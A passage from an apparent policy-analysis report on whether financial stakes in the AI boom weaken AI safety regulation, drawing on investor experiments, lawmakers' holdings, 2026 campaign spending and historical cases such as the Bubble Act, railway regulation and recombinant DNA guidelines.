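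People who traded real shares with real money moved to the right on questions about fairness, inequality and the role of luck in success. The shift was 11–14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. They also moved to the right on taxation and market regulation. Their support for letting people invest their national insurance savings in the stock market rose by about 7.5 percentage points, almost a third above its original level. Participants' profits or losses made little difference. Margalit and Shayo found no significant effect from the sports assets or the pretend money.

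The English result suggests that new shareholders would be less willing to regulate AI companies. But testing AI models for dangerous abilities is partly a security measure, and the Israeli investors became more willing to make concessions to reduce a security threat. Those who disliked risk raised their estimates of the economic benefits of peace the most, apparently because they had come to see the status quo as more dangerous. Someone who followed bank shares might similarly come to worry about AI-assisted attacks and favor testing, while someone who followed Nvidia might learn that its shares fall when a slowdown seems more likely, and so oppose a slowdown. Neither experiment shows which of these reactions American investors would have.

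A more basic difference is that the experiments by Jha and Shayo and by Margalit and Shayo measured what happens when people start trading, whereas the AI boom has mostly made existing owners richer. If doubling a stake from $50 to $100 hardly matters, tripling the value of someone's retirement fund may not matter much either. But $50 and $100 are small sums, and people may respond differently when their retirement savings are involved. A retirement fund also requires no weekly decisions, so its owner may learn less from it than the participants learned from their £50.

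### Lawmakers and officials

A lawmaker can have far more at stake than a typical voter. Members of Congress may own and trade shares in companies their laws affect, provided they report their trades. The federal law that bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances does not apply to members of Congress or the president.

The best-known example of AI wealth in Congress is the family of Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat and former speaker of the House. In December 2024 her husband used options to buy 50,000 Nvidia shares at $12 each, when they were worth almost $7 million in total. Weeks later he bought options on Alphabet, Amazon and Tempus AI, a medical AI company. A 90-day delay to Nvidia's profits would lower the value of those 50,000 shares by about $160,000, nearly as much as a member of Congress earns in a year.

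Pelosi opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, in August 2024. But she also represented San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it even though he owned much of xAI, a developer of frontier models, so the size of someone's AI holdings does not determine which side they take.

Studies of other industries have found a connection between lawmakers' investments and their votes. *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy*, by Ahmed Tahoun and Laurence van Lent, found that members of Congress with more wealth in financial companies were more likely to support the rescue of American banks in the 2008 votes. Tahoun's earlier study, *The Role of Stock Ownership by US Members of Congress on the Market for Political Favors* (2014), found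 that members tended to own shares in companies that contributed to their campaigns. Companies with a stronger overlap between members' share ownership and campaign contributions also won more government contracts.

These are correlations. A member may invest in banks because the district depends on them, and for the same reason would support a rescue even without owning shares. The bank rescue also affected the value of members' investments unusually directly, whereas a disclosure rule for AI developers would hardly change the price of Microsoft shares. British lawmakers who held railway shares in the 1840s are a closer parallel because they were voting on an industry in the middle of a boom.

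There seems to be no study linking lawmakers' holdings to their votes on AI safety. The most prominent Senate vote on AI regulation would be little help because almost every senator voted the same way. In July 2025, they voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Much of the industry had wanted the moratorium, so senators with AI-linked shares voted against the industry's wishes. But the margin overstates their independence, since some of the moratorium's supporters joined the majority once they knew they had lost.

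David Sacks is the clearest case in the executive branch. In 2025 the White House gave him ethics waivers that let him work on cryptocurrency and AI policy while keeping some related investments. The New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI (*Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends*, 2025). Sacks denied having a conflict of interest.

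Sacks later made the phone call that helped stop the May 2026 order, but we can't tell whether his investments influenced him. A venture capitalist who thinks AI will enrich the country and that regulation will hold it back is likely to invest in AI companies and to oppose rules for them. Such a person would probably give the same advice after selling every share. To separate the effect of money from the effect of belief, a researcher would have to follow officials who were made to sell their holdings and see whether their positions changed.

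The president's own investments could matter too. Trump's disclosures for the autumn of 2025 listed purchases of bonds issued by Meta, Broadcom and Intel, among many other companies. Bondholders receive fixed payments and lose little when a healthy company's profits are delayed, so these bonds gave him much less reason to fear a safety rule than shares of the same value would have.

### Donors and the 2026 elections

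Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest political group, favors light regulation and a single national standard. It is a network built around a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the group $12.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). NOTUS lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the other main donors.

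The network told NOTUS it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, including money for affiliated nonprofits. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) put the total at $140 million in August. Not all of that money appears in public filings. Citation Needed, which tracks the filings, counts $80.8 million raised by the network's super PACs and $37.6 million spent for or against candidates. Its data include ads from as late as mid-October. One of the affiliated nonprofits, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

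Supporters of regulation also had large sums to spend. By late June, groups that favor safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections and industry-friendly groups $22 million, according to figures from the publication Transformer cited by Fortune (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, one of the largest safety groups. The totals grew afterwards. The nonprofit OpenSecrets counted $43.3 million spent on congressional races alone by mid-July (WYSU, 2026), and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future still had $31 million in reserve.

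Results in individual races were mixed. The figures below cover spending through May and come from Guardrails Alliance, a group that campaigns against the industry's political spending.

| Democratic primary for the House | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district | $4.16 million for Alex Bores, $2.86 million against | Bores lost |
| Illinois's 2nd district | $1.43 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. | Jackson lost |
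| Illinois's 8th district | $1.14 million for Melissa Bean | Bean won |

Bores had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future made him its main target. Its campaign against him cost $8 million, according to Arizona Capitol Times. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, another Democrat. The industry's spending may have contributed to his defeat, but Lasher also had the retiring congressman's support, and safety groups had spent millions supporting Bores.

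Fox News reports that Leading the Future also claimed primary victories in North Carolina and Texas. Such claims are weak evidence of influence, because a committee can raise its success rate by backing candidates who were likely to win anyway. Fortune concluded that AI companies had received very little for their spending across 35 elections. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry association, told the magazine it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

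Older research also suggests that donations have less influence than people suppose. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four, contributions had no significant effect or seemed to have the opposite effect to the one expected. The three researchers argued that donors often give because they enjoy taking part in politics, not because they expect a profit. But this research predates super PACs and dealt mainly with contributions subject to legal limits.

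The sums are small beside what shareholders might lose. Leading the Future's $140 million is about 0.03% of the $440 billion that a compulsory 90-day wait would cost under the delay formula. For AI shareholders as a group, the spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a wait by one in 3,000.

Political giving is a worse deal for an individual donor. Suppose someone with $2 billion in AI companies gives $12.5 million. A 90-day wait would cost this donor about $48 million, so the gift would be profitable only if it lowered the chance of a wait by more than 26 percentage points. Most of the benefit would go to shareholders who gave nothing. Selfish donors would therefore give little even if the stakes for the whole industry were enormous, so the modest totals are not evidence that investors expect safety rules to cost them little.

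Spending can also influence lawmakers without changing who wins. A state legislator who watched the campaign against Bores may decide not to sponsor a similar bill. The cryptocurrency industry set a precedent in 2024, when its committees spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, who lost. Nobody can count the bills that legislators didn't introduce because they feared being targeted. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that the industry's spending has made AI a more visible issue for voters, and many voters favor stricter rules.

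A financial stake in AI does not explain which side donors took. Anthropic's value depends on AI at least as much as Andreessen's or Brockman's wealth does, yet the company funded candidates who support regulation. It may believe that rules will prevent a disaster, or it may expect them to hurt its rivals more than itself. The boom has given both camps more to spend, which has probably made fights over AI rules more expensive without clearly favoring either side.

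### The federal government as an owner

In August 2025 the US government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded the company but not yet paid. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most questions, so it gained a financial interest in Intel but little control. In May 2026 the government also announced stakes in several quantum computing companies.

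The government has also arranged to receive a share of the revenue from chip exports. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for permission to sell them. That December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip there if the government received 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in January 2026 the administration imposed the charge as a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to other countries.

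The government's stake in Intel is too small to give it much reason to fear a safety rule. Valued at its purchase price, the stake would lose about $210 million in a 2.4% fall, roughly what the federal government spends in 15 minutes. Intel makes chips, not frontier models, so testing or licensing would affect it only if developers ordered less equipment. Intel's shares fell 29% in a single day in October, far more than a 90-day wait would be likely to make them fall.

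The federal government already had a financial interest in the future profits of every successful AI company, whether or not it owned shares, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. For now, the tax raises less from AI companies than the size of the boom suggests, because a 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. California's budget depends more directly on AI share prices, through the state's taxes on personal income.

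Revenue from chip exports creates a more direct conflict of interest. Export controls are meant to keep powerful chips away from China, but at a 25% rate the government receives $250 million for every $1 billion in sales it allows there. The controls are mainly a national security measure and do not belong on the ladder of safety rules. Still, a government that charged developers a share of revenue for permission to release their models would have the same incentive to approve releases.

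Research on public ownership gives some reason for concern. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones were more likely to break clean air and drinking water laws, and regulators were less likely to punish them. The comparison with Intel is imperfect because governments owned those facilities outright, while the federal government has only a minority stake in Intel.

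Ownership can also make regulation easier. The Treasury owned about 61% of General Motors when the government completed stricter fuel-economy standards for new cars in April 2010, and the company supported the standards. In 2025 the government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A similar share in an AI developer could let a president block the release of a dangerous model without a new law, but a president who wanted faster development could choose not to use the veto.

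General Motors accepted government ownership because it was bankrupt and needed public money. AI developers that can still raise money from private investors have little reason to give a president a veto over their models. The government is more likely to get that kind of control after a crash, when developers may have no other source of money.

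## Did governments loosen financial rules in earlier booms?

The AI boom is a single case and has not ended, but many financial booms ended long ago, and historians have recorded what governments did to financial rules before and after each crash. Most of these rules protected investors, depositors or the banking system, so they differ from AI safety regulation. They are still evidence of how governments treat limits on an industry while it is making people rich.

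### Ten booms and crashes

*Regulatory Cycles: Revisiting the Political Economy of Financial Crises* (2018) is the broadest comparison. Its author, Jihad Dagher of the International Monetary Fund, also helped to develop the model of competent and incompetent politicians. The paper covers Britain's South Sea Bubble of 1720 and crisis of 1825, the American boom of the 1920s, the Japanese, Swedish and South Korean booms of the 1980s and 1990s, the dot-com boom, and the housing booms of the 2000s in the United States, Ireland and Spain. Dagher started with Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber's well-known list of the ten greatest bubbles. He dropped the Dutch tulip mania as economically unimportant, the French Mississippi Bubble as too similar to the South Sea Bubble, and a crisis over government debt. He added the 1825 crisis partly to follow one country through two successive cycles.

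Dagher calls a policy pro-cyclical if it helps credit and asset prices grow during a boom and restricts credit during the bust. Weaker supervision during a boom also counts. Even a sensible modernization of banking law counts as loosening if it encouraged a boom.

By this standard, Dagher finds that in almost every case governments relaxed rules or enforced them less, and often subsidized borrowing as well. After the crash, the governing party usually lost power, and its successor passed new laws and created new agencies. In surveys of bank regulation taken between 2001 and 2011, countries tightened their rules more when a banking crisis had cost taxpayers more.

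Much of the loosening required no new law. Ireland's financial regulator, set up in 2003, set broad principles and let banks decide how to meet them. It could have made directors confirm that their banks were obeying the rules, but it dropped the idea after the industry objected. By 2006, nearly a third of new mortgages covered the full price of the home. In 1984, Japan's finance ministry dissolved a division that regulated financial institutions. The ministry's inspectors could audit a bank only once every two or three years.

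Sweden fits the pattern least well. It removed limits on private bond issues in 1982 and on bank lending in 1985, and share prices more than doubled in the next three years. When the boom collapsed, bank losses reached about 12% of GDP. But Dagher found little evidence that supervision had deteriorated, that private interests had dictated the reforms or that the government had promoted risky loans. After the crash, Sweden supervised its banks more closely but kept loosening its financial rules.

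Dagher suggests that strong institutions and low corruption protected Sweden from the usual cycle. Another possible reason is that Swedes had less cause to blame weak bank rules for the crash, because the central bank had ended the boom by raising interest rates to defend the country's fixed exchange rate. One case isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### The Bubble Act, 1720 to 1826

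The South Sea Company held a British monopoly on trade with Spanish South America but did little trading. Its main business was government debt. In 1720, it bribed politicians to help it win the right to convert much of the national debt into its own shares. Many members of Parliament owned shares, and the price rose from about £120 in January to around £550 in early June.

Other new companies were competing for the same investors' money. In June Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which required new joint-stock companies (those with tradable shares) to get its approval and barred companies from activities outside their charters. In *The Bubble Act*, Ron Harris (1994) concludes that the act was special-interest legislation, citing direct evidence that the South Sea Company was involved in its passage. But when the attorney general prosecuted three of the rival companies, investors panicked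 and the South Sea Company's shares fell along with the rest.

The first law in this cycle was therefore a restriction that Parliament adopted during a boom to benefit the leading company. Dagher still counts it as pro-cyclical because its purpose was to keep South Sea shares rising. His classification is reasonable, but it shows how much the pattern depends on judgments about purpose. A leading AI developer could support licensing for the same reason, and a strict rule would then be a product of the boom.

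After the crash, Parliament confiscated the directors' profits and expelled several of its own members, including the chancellor of the exchequer. The Bubble Act stayed in force for a century, which Dagher takes as a sign of lasting hostility to financial markets. Harris thinks the act had limited legal and economic effects, in which case governments gave up little by keeping it.

The next great boom began in about 1822. British investors bought the bonds of newly independent Latin American states and shares in mining companies. One promoter raised a loan for Poyais, a country he had made up. Companies recruited members of Parliament as directors, and the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, became president of a company that hoped to revive the silk industry. Some legislators wanted to enforce the Bubble Act more strictly, but colleagues with money in the new companies resisted, and in June 1825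 Parliament repealed it.

The panic came in the last months of 1825, so the repeal was not a response to it. Dagher attributes the repeal mainly to private interests, but Harris (1997), whose research Dagher relies on, argues that judges' attitudes and the workings of the courts mattered as well as lobbying.

More than 10% of England's country banks went bankrupt during the panic or shortly afterwards, according to David Scott in *Policing the First Global Financial Crisis*. Until then, the Bank of England had been the country's only joint-stock bank. To make banking more stable, Parliament removed a restriction in 1826 by allowing other joint-stock banks to form more than 65 miles from London, because banks with more partners would have more capital to survive a run. Of the three main laws in this cycle, only the repeal of 1825 clearly fits the idea that governments loosen rules in booms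 and tighten them after crashes.

### American rules in the 1990s and 2000s

In 1993 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting rules, proposed that companies subtract the value of employees' stock options from their reported profits. Technology companies, which paid many of their staff in options, objected strongly. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging the board to drop the plan. The resolution had no legal force, but that December the board decided to require only that companies disclose the value in footnotes. It tried again after the dot-com crash. The House voted in 2004 to block most of the new rule, but the Senate did not act, and the rule took effect.

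The Senate voted before the dot-com boom had properly begun, so this dispute is not a clear example of a boom weakening a rule. Most economists date the bubble from the second half of the 1990s. Technology companies already had enough political support to defeat the proposal before the bubble raised their share prices.

Congress loosened other rules while prices were rising. In 1995 it overrode President Clinton's veto to make it harder for shareholders to sue companies for fraud, and in 1998 it stopped them from bringing these suits as class actions in state courts instead. The budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) stopped growing in real terms just as trading began to grow rapidly. In 1999 Congress repealed the main parts of the Glass-Steagall Act, which had separated commercial from investment banking since the Great Depression.

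The dispute over derivatives began in the same years. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Banks traded most of them privately, with little oversight. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, warned of the dangers and suggested asking the public whether this market needed rules. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan and SEC chair Arthur Levitt opposed the idea. Rubin argued that oversight by Born's agency would create uncertainty over trillions of dollars of transactions.

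Born left in 1999. In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which exempted private derivatives between large participants from most of the commission's requirements. These contracts had a face value of about $80 trillion. The Nasdaq had already lost about half its value when the law passed, but banking and derivatives were still thriving, and the crash did not make Congress more cautious about them. Many economists later blamed the law for contributing to the 2008 crisis, and Greenspan was among the officials who came to see it as a mistake.

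Congress tightened the rules for public companies with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The act set up a body to oversee auditors, protected whistleblowers and dealt with debts that companies kept off their balance sheets. It came more than two years after share prices peaked, but about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed and within weeks after a huge accounting fraud was discovered at the telecom company WorldCom. These scandals probably did more to produce the law than the fall in prices.

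Meanwhile, regulators relaxed rules for banks and mortgage lenders. In 2004 the agency that supervises national banks used federal pre-emption to override state laws against predatory lending, much as the Trump administration later hoped to override state AI laws. The SEC let large investment banks calculate their capital by a new method that allowed them to borrow more. In return the banks accepted supervision, but they could withdraw from it at any time. The SEC ended the program in 2008.

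After the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which raised capital requirements, brought new oversight to large financial companies and created a consumer protection agency. The act ran to nearly 2,300 pages and required regulators to write 390 further rules. By the end of 2015, when the next boom in share prices was well under way, regulators had met 267 of these requirements and had not yet proposed rules for 83.

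In February 2017, nine days after the Dow Jones average first passed 20,000, Trump ordered a review of financial regulation. A year later, just after the Senate voted to relax the rules for small and mid-sized banks, Dagher wrote on the website ProMarket that the pendulum was swinging back toward looser regulation. The resulting law, which Trump signed in May 2018, left most of Dodd-Frank in place but raised the size at which a bank automatically faces the strictest federal standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion.

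Party politics explains part of this rollback. In 2012, when share prices were much lower, the Republican presidential candidate had already promised to repeal Dodd-Frank, and by 2017 the party controlled the White House and Congress. But 16 Democratic senators also voted for the 2018 law. Rising prices and a decade without a banking crisis may have made them more willing to support it, although many also had local banks to please.

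### Weaknesses in the pattern

Dagher chose booms that ended in crashes. This would exaggerate how often governments loosen rules in booms if loosening makes a crash more likely. Suppose governments loosen rules in 40 of 100 booms, and 20 of those 40 end in a crash, compared with 5 of the other 60. Someone who studies just the 25 crashes will find that governments loosened rules before 20 of them, or 80%, although they did so in 40% of all booms. A fair test would also include booms that did not end in a crash.

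Loosening financial rules may also cause a boom instead of resulting from it. *Regulation, financial crises, and liberalization traps* (Marchionne, Pisicoli and Fratianni, 2021) cites earlier research in which financial liberalization came before about 70% of banking crises. A boom can only have made a government less willing to regulate if prices rose before the government acted. The table shows whether they did for some of the main changes that Dagher describes.

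| Loosening | Was the boom already under way? |
|---|---|
| Britain repeals the Bubble Act, 1825 | Yes, for about three years |
| Japan relaxes rules on banks and bond markets, from the early 1980s | Not at first; share and land prices took off around 1985 |
| Sweden removes limits on bank lending, 1985 | No, the main boom followed |
| South Korea frees short-term foreign borrowing and corporate investment, 1993–94 | No, growth had slowed |
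| United States repeals Glass-Steagall, 1999 | Yes |
| Ireland adopts "light-touch" supervision, 2003 | Yes, since the mid-1990s |
| United States overrides state lending laws, 2004 | Yes |

South Korea is the clearest counterexample, because its government loosened the rules before the boom. Growth had fallen from 8–9% a year to just over 5%, and officials who feared a weak economy wanted to revive investment, as Block's theory of business confidence would predict. The British repeal is better evidence for the effect of a boom, since it came too late to have caused the rise in prices. It may not have done much to cause the crash either. Alexander Dick's *On the Financial Crisis, 1825-26* traces the roots of the crisis to earlier measures meant to stabilize the financial system.

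Regulation is also hard to measure. The number of American financial regulators fell from the early 1990s until the mid-2000s and rose after the crisis, which supports Dagher's account. But spending on staff at Ireland's central bank rose throughout the boom, even as the government openly promoted light supervision. Marchionne and colleagues use a single rating of financial freedom for each of 138 countries, and find that crises are most likely where regulation is moderate. They note that earlier studies reached conflicting results depending on which rules they measured. Dagher relies mostly on historians' judgments, which can reflect weak enforcement that budget figures don't show. But historians who know that a boom ended badly may look harder for signs of negligence.

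### Do independent regulators resist?

*Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation* (Müller, 2019), a European Systemic Risk Board working paper, examined 221 elections in 58 countries from 2000 to 2014. Because it studied elections, it avoids selecting only crashes. Macroprudential rules protect the financial system as a whole, for example by making banks hold more capital against mortgages. Regulators are supposed to tighten them in booms, but voters may resent the higher cost of borrowing.

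Müller's basic equation is

ΔR = country effect + quarter effect + β × E + controls + error

Müller compared changes in countries' capital requirements for particular kinds of loan, mostly mortgages and consumer credit, in the quarter before an election with changes in other quarters. The estimated pre-election change was 0.029 lower, meaning looser policy, after controlling for economic conditions, and 0.041 lower when comparing quarters within the same country and year. The average quarterly change was a tightening of 0.011, so the pre-election effect was more than enough to cancel it.

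The effect more than doubled in credit booms and was concentrated before close elections (β = −0.053, compared with −0.005 when the result was more predictable). Before elections, regulators mostly held off tightening the rules and seldom loosened them, and they did not clearly catch up afterwards. Müller found no sign that bank lobbying explained this. The cycle was no stronger in countries with more concentrated or better-connected banks, which suggests that politicians were trying to please voters.

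Central bank independence helped less than many economists expected. Elections had less influence on interest rates in countries with independent central banks, but where the central bank also controlled macroprudential rules, its independence made little difference to electoral influence on those rules. Müller suggests that this is because it is easier to see who loses from limits on mortgages than from a change in interest rates, and because a government can offset the limits by cutting taxes on home purchases. The electoral cycle in macroprudential rules disappeared in countries where a committee of several agencies could impose rules, but not where the committee could only advise. In the version published in 2023, Müller also reports a stronger cycle where regulators have close ties to politicians.

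These results now look fragile. Gáspár, Sandström and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis in *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation* and obtained the same estimates from the same data. But the effect vanished when they added more recent years, and they suspect that the original finding depended on only a few rule changes. Müller's figures support this suspicion. The sample contains 51 changes in the main type of capital requirement, and only about 6% of quarters came just before an election. If elections had no effect, we would expect about three of the changes to fall in those quarters. None did, which is suggestive but not enough to firmly conclude which institutions resist pressure.

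The American disputes show a limit to independence that these data do not capture. Born led an independent agency and could ignore the Treasury's advice, but Congress could take away the agency's authority over derivatives. The accounting board was outside the government, yet a nonbinding vote helped make it back down. An independent AI regulator could likewise resist presidential pressure to approve a model, but it would still depend on Congress for its powers and probably its budget.

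### How far this applies to AI

Booms probably have a stronger effect on financial rules than on AI safety rules. When a government relaxes lending rules, credit grows, prices rise further and more people can buy homes. Müller found the election effect mainly in rules on mortgages and consumer loans, with much less evidence of it in general requirements for banks. A test for dangerous AI models doesn't limit people's borrowing, so politicians have less to gain with voters by removing it.

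Public opinion also differs between the AI boom and those earlier booms. In a long-running American survey that Dagher cites, confidence in banks peaked near the height of both the dot-com and the housing booms, when banks were taking large risks. Most Americans remain worried about AI even after years of rising share prices. A crash would also teach voters less about AI safety than a banking crisis teaches them about bank rules. A banking crisis is direct evidence that those rules were too weak, but a fall in Nvidia's shares wouldn't show whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

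AI developers also face few binding safety rules that a government could loosen. A government under pressure is more likely to block new ones, so the derivatives dispute is the closest parallel. Born wanted to begin by asking questions, and her opponents said even that threatened an enormous market. David Sacks objected to the voluntary review of AI models in May 2026 partly because it might lead to compulsory licensing. In both disputes, opponents treated a mild first step as dangerous because of what might follow, and the size of the market made that fear more persuasive. But few voters in 1998 had heard of private derivatives, so Rubin and Greenspan could dismiss Born's warning at little political risk. Officials who block AI safety rules take a greater risk because most of the public wants them.

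## What happened to safety rules in earlier technology booms?

Railways, aircraft and genetic engineering are closer parallels to AI than finance is, because all three raised fears of physical harm around the time investors began putting large sums into them. The early commercial internet raised a milder fear, about privacy. Governments treated these four technologies very differently, and the size of each investment boom explains only part of the difference.

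### Railway bills in the 1840s

In the 1840s, a British railway company needed an act of Parliament to build a line, because it had to force landowners to sell. Parliament authorized 805 miles of new railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Investment peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national government's budget was about £50 million. Odlyzko calculates that the same share of the American economy in 2010 would have been over $1 trillion, about 7% of GDP. Furman estimates that US data-center investment is now 2.5% of GDP.

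In 1844 a parliamentary committee under William Gladstone, the future prime minister, recommended that a government body examine each proposed railway line before Parliament considered it. The government set up a five-member Railway Board under Lord Dalhousie, a minister at the Board of Trade (the commerce ministry). The board lasted eleven months, from August 6, 1844 to July 10, 1845, according to British History Online's *Committee of the Privy Council for trade and plantations 1786-1870* (1974).

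The Railway Board advised Parliament on whether a line would serve the public and which of several competing routes was best. Safety was handled separately through inspections of new lines, which the Board of Trade gained the power to carry out in 1840 and which became compulsory in 1842, according to the Peel Web, a history website. The Railway Board was therefore closer to today's data-center limits than to safety regulation, but its fate shows how Parliament treated an independent check on a booming industry.

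Newspapers and lawmakers soon accused the board of secrecy, favoring certain companies and letting speculators learn its decisions early. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Dalhousie replied in February 1845 that the board's reports were only advice, and that the one member who had owned railway shares had sold all of them three months before the board began examining schemes. Five months later he announced that the board would stop judging the merits of railways, partly because of "the feeling which had been evinced by Parliament".

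Parliament had followed most of the board's advice. In Hansard's *Railways and the Board of Trade*, Dalhousie says that the House of Commons had decided on 151 of the schemes the board reviewed, confirming the board's opinion on 123 and directly reversing it on six. Another nine decisions differed because of compromises or changed circumstances, and his figures don't account for the other 13. Members of Parliament (MPs) seem to have objected less to the board's conclusions than to sharing their power to decide.

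Hansard records an MP's complaint that the Commons' railway committee of 1837 had included only two people with an interest in railways, whereas the list proposed in 1844 had twelve railway directors or shareholders. To limit such conflicts, Parliament began sending railway bills to committees of five MPs who had no investment in the lines they judged and whose constituents had no local interest in them. But two MPs could still help each other. Viscount Pollington, MP for Pontefract, sat on the committee that judged a line to Guildford. Ross Donnelly Mangles, MP for Guildford, had several thousand pounds invested in that line and sat on the committee that judged a railway from which Pontefract stood to gain. Both committees approved the lines.

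Esteves and Geisler Mesevage (2021), in *Private Benefits, Public Vices*, tested how common such trades were. They began with two tables, one showing which MPs judged which railways (O) and the other showing which MPs had an interest in which railways (V). Combining them gives

M = O × V′

where V′ is V with its rows and columns swapped. Each entry in M counts the railways that one MP judged and another had an interest in. A trade was possible when two MPs each judged a railway that the other cared about, or when three MPs formed a circle. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage then measured how strongly an MP's success in getting favored lines approved rose with the success of his possible trading partners. They call this strength ρ, and it averaged about 0.83 in 1845 and 0.55 in 1846. The number of extra approvals for each MP who could trade was about

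ρ × λ × N ÷ (1 − (ρ × λ)²)

where N is the average number of partners and λ is the average weight of each link between them. For 1845, with λ at 0.27 and N at 3.7, this gives 0.87 approvals for each of 42 MPs, or about 36 railways. A similar calculation gives about 37 for 1846. Together these are nearly a quarter of the lines that Parliament approved in the two years.

MPs could not have planned the trades when they invested, because they did not yet know which committees they would join. The result also held when Esteves and Geisler Mesevage accounted for the Railway Board's recommendations for 1845. But they counted both personal investments and lines through an MP's constituency as "interests", so their study cannot show how much of the trading was for private profit. An MP who wanted a railway for his town was responding to voters, as a governor who wants a data center may be today.

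Companies that could have benefited from vote trading later had lower market values than other new railways. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage estimate that investors lost between a third of 1% and 1% of GDP in total. A stronger board might not have prevented this waste. Odlyzko (2016) argues in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual* that officials shared the public's mistaken enthusiasm for direct lines between large cities, which missed much of the local traffic that railways depended on. Central planning could have produced an even less efficient network.

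In April 1846, during Britain's railway boom, a member of the House of Lords called for a government department to report on all railway schemes, according to Hansard. That August, the government appointed new Commissioners of Railways to take over the Board of Trade's railway powers. Parliament authorized more track that year than in any other. It abolished the commissioners in 1851, after railway shares had crashed. This timing does not fit a simple pattern of loose rules in booms and strict rules after crashes.

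### The long wait for compulsory brakes

Inspectors could examine a new line before it opened, but for decades they could only advise companies on how to run their trains. They wanted continuous brakes, which act on every carriage, not just the engine and guard's van. They also wanted these brakes to be automatic, so that they would come on if part of the train broke away. In 1877 the president of the Board of Trade told the companies there was no reason for further delay. Inspectors recommended automatic brakes in reports on many hundreds of accidents over the next twelve years, according to Hansard.

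Many companies still did not fit them, partly because of the cost. Another reason was that companies chose brakes in which their own officers had a financial interest, according to an account in the Catskill Archive. When carriages with different brake systems ran together, the crew had to rely on hand brakes.

On June 12, 1889, a crowded Sunday school excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh in Ireland. When the crew uncoupled the rear carriages, the continuous brakes on those carriages released because they were not automatic. The carriages ran back down the hill into the next train. The accident killed 80 people and injured 260, according to ORR, Britain's present rail regulator. Eleven years earlier, an inspector had told the railway company that automatic brakes would have prevented another collision on its railway.

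Within 79 days, Parliament passed a law that let the Board of Trade require automatic brakes on passenger trains and signalling that kept trains a safe distance apart. One MP, John Brunner, objected that passengers would be safer if the government left the choice of equipment to "those who understand them best", according to Hansard. The government met part of this objection by setting conditions that several existing brakes satisfied, instead of naming one design.

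The first version of the bill would also have required safer couplings between wagons. Railway workers often had to step between wagons to couple them, and many were crushed to death by the buffers. According to Hansard, the minister, Michael Hicks Beach, said on July 23 that he had to drop these clauses because of "very large and persistent opposition". Another MP blamed the owners of private wagons more than the railway companies. Parliament passed protections for passengers within weeks of a disaster, but not the coupling rule, although workers were dying every year.

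Railways were an established industry with expensive equipment and many customers who had no other way to travel, which better explains why automatic brakes were not required until 1889. The boom of the 1840s cannot explain the delay, because railway shares had crashed four decades earlier and automatic brakes became practical only in the 1870s.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces together. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, especially since many experiments used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, more than 140 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories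 took precautions that matched the estimated danger.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines, which it released on June 23, 1976. They called for facilities ranging from ordinary laboratories for harmless organisms to sealed rooms with airlocks for the most dangerous ones. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, preferred guidelines to a law because he could revise them quickly. Scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing government funding.

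Sources disagree about whether companies had to follow the guidelines. The National Library of Medicine reports that federal agencies used their existing powers to make private laboratories comply, but The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, written while Congress was considering new laws, reports that industry could experiment without any restrictions. The Crimson's account fits better with the bills before Congress, since one of their main purposes was to extend the guidelines to everyone.

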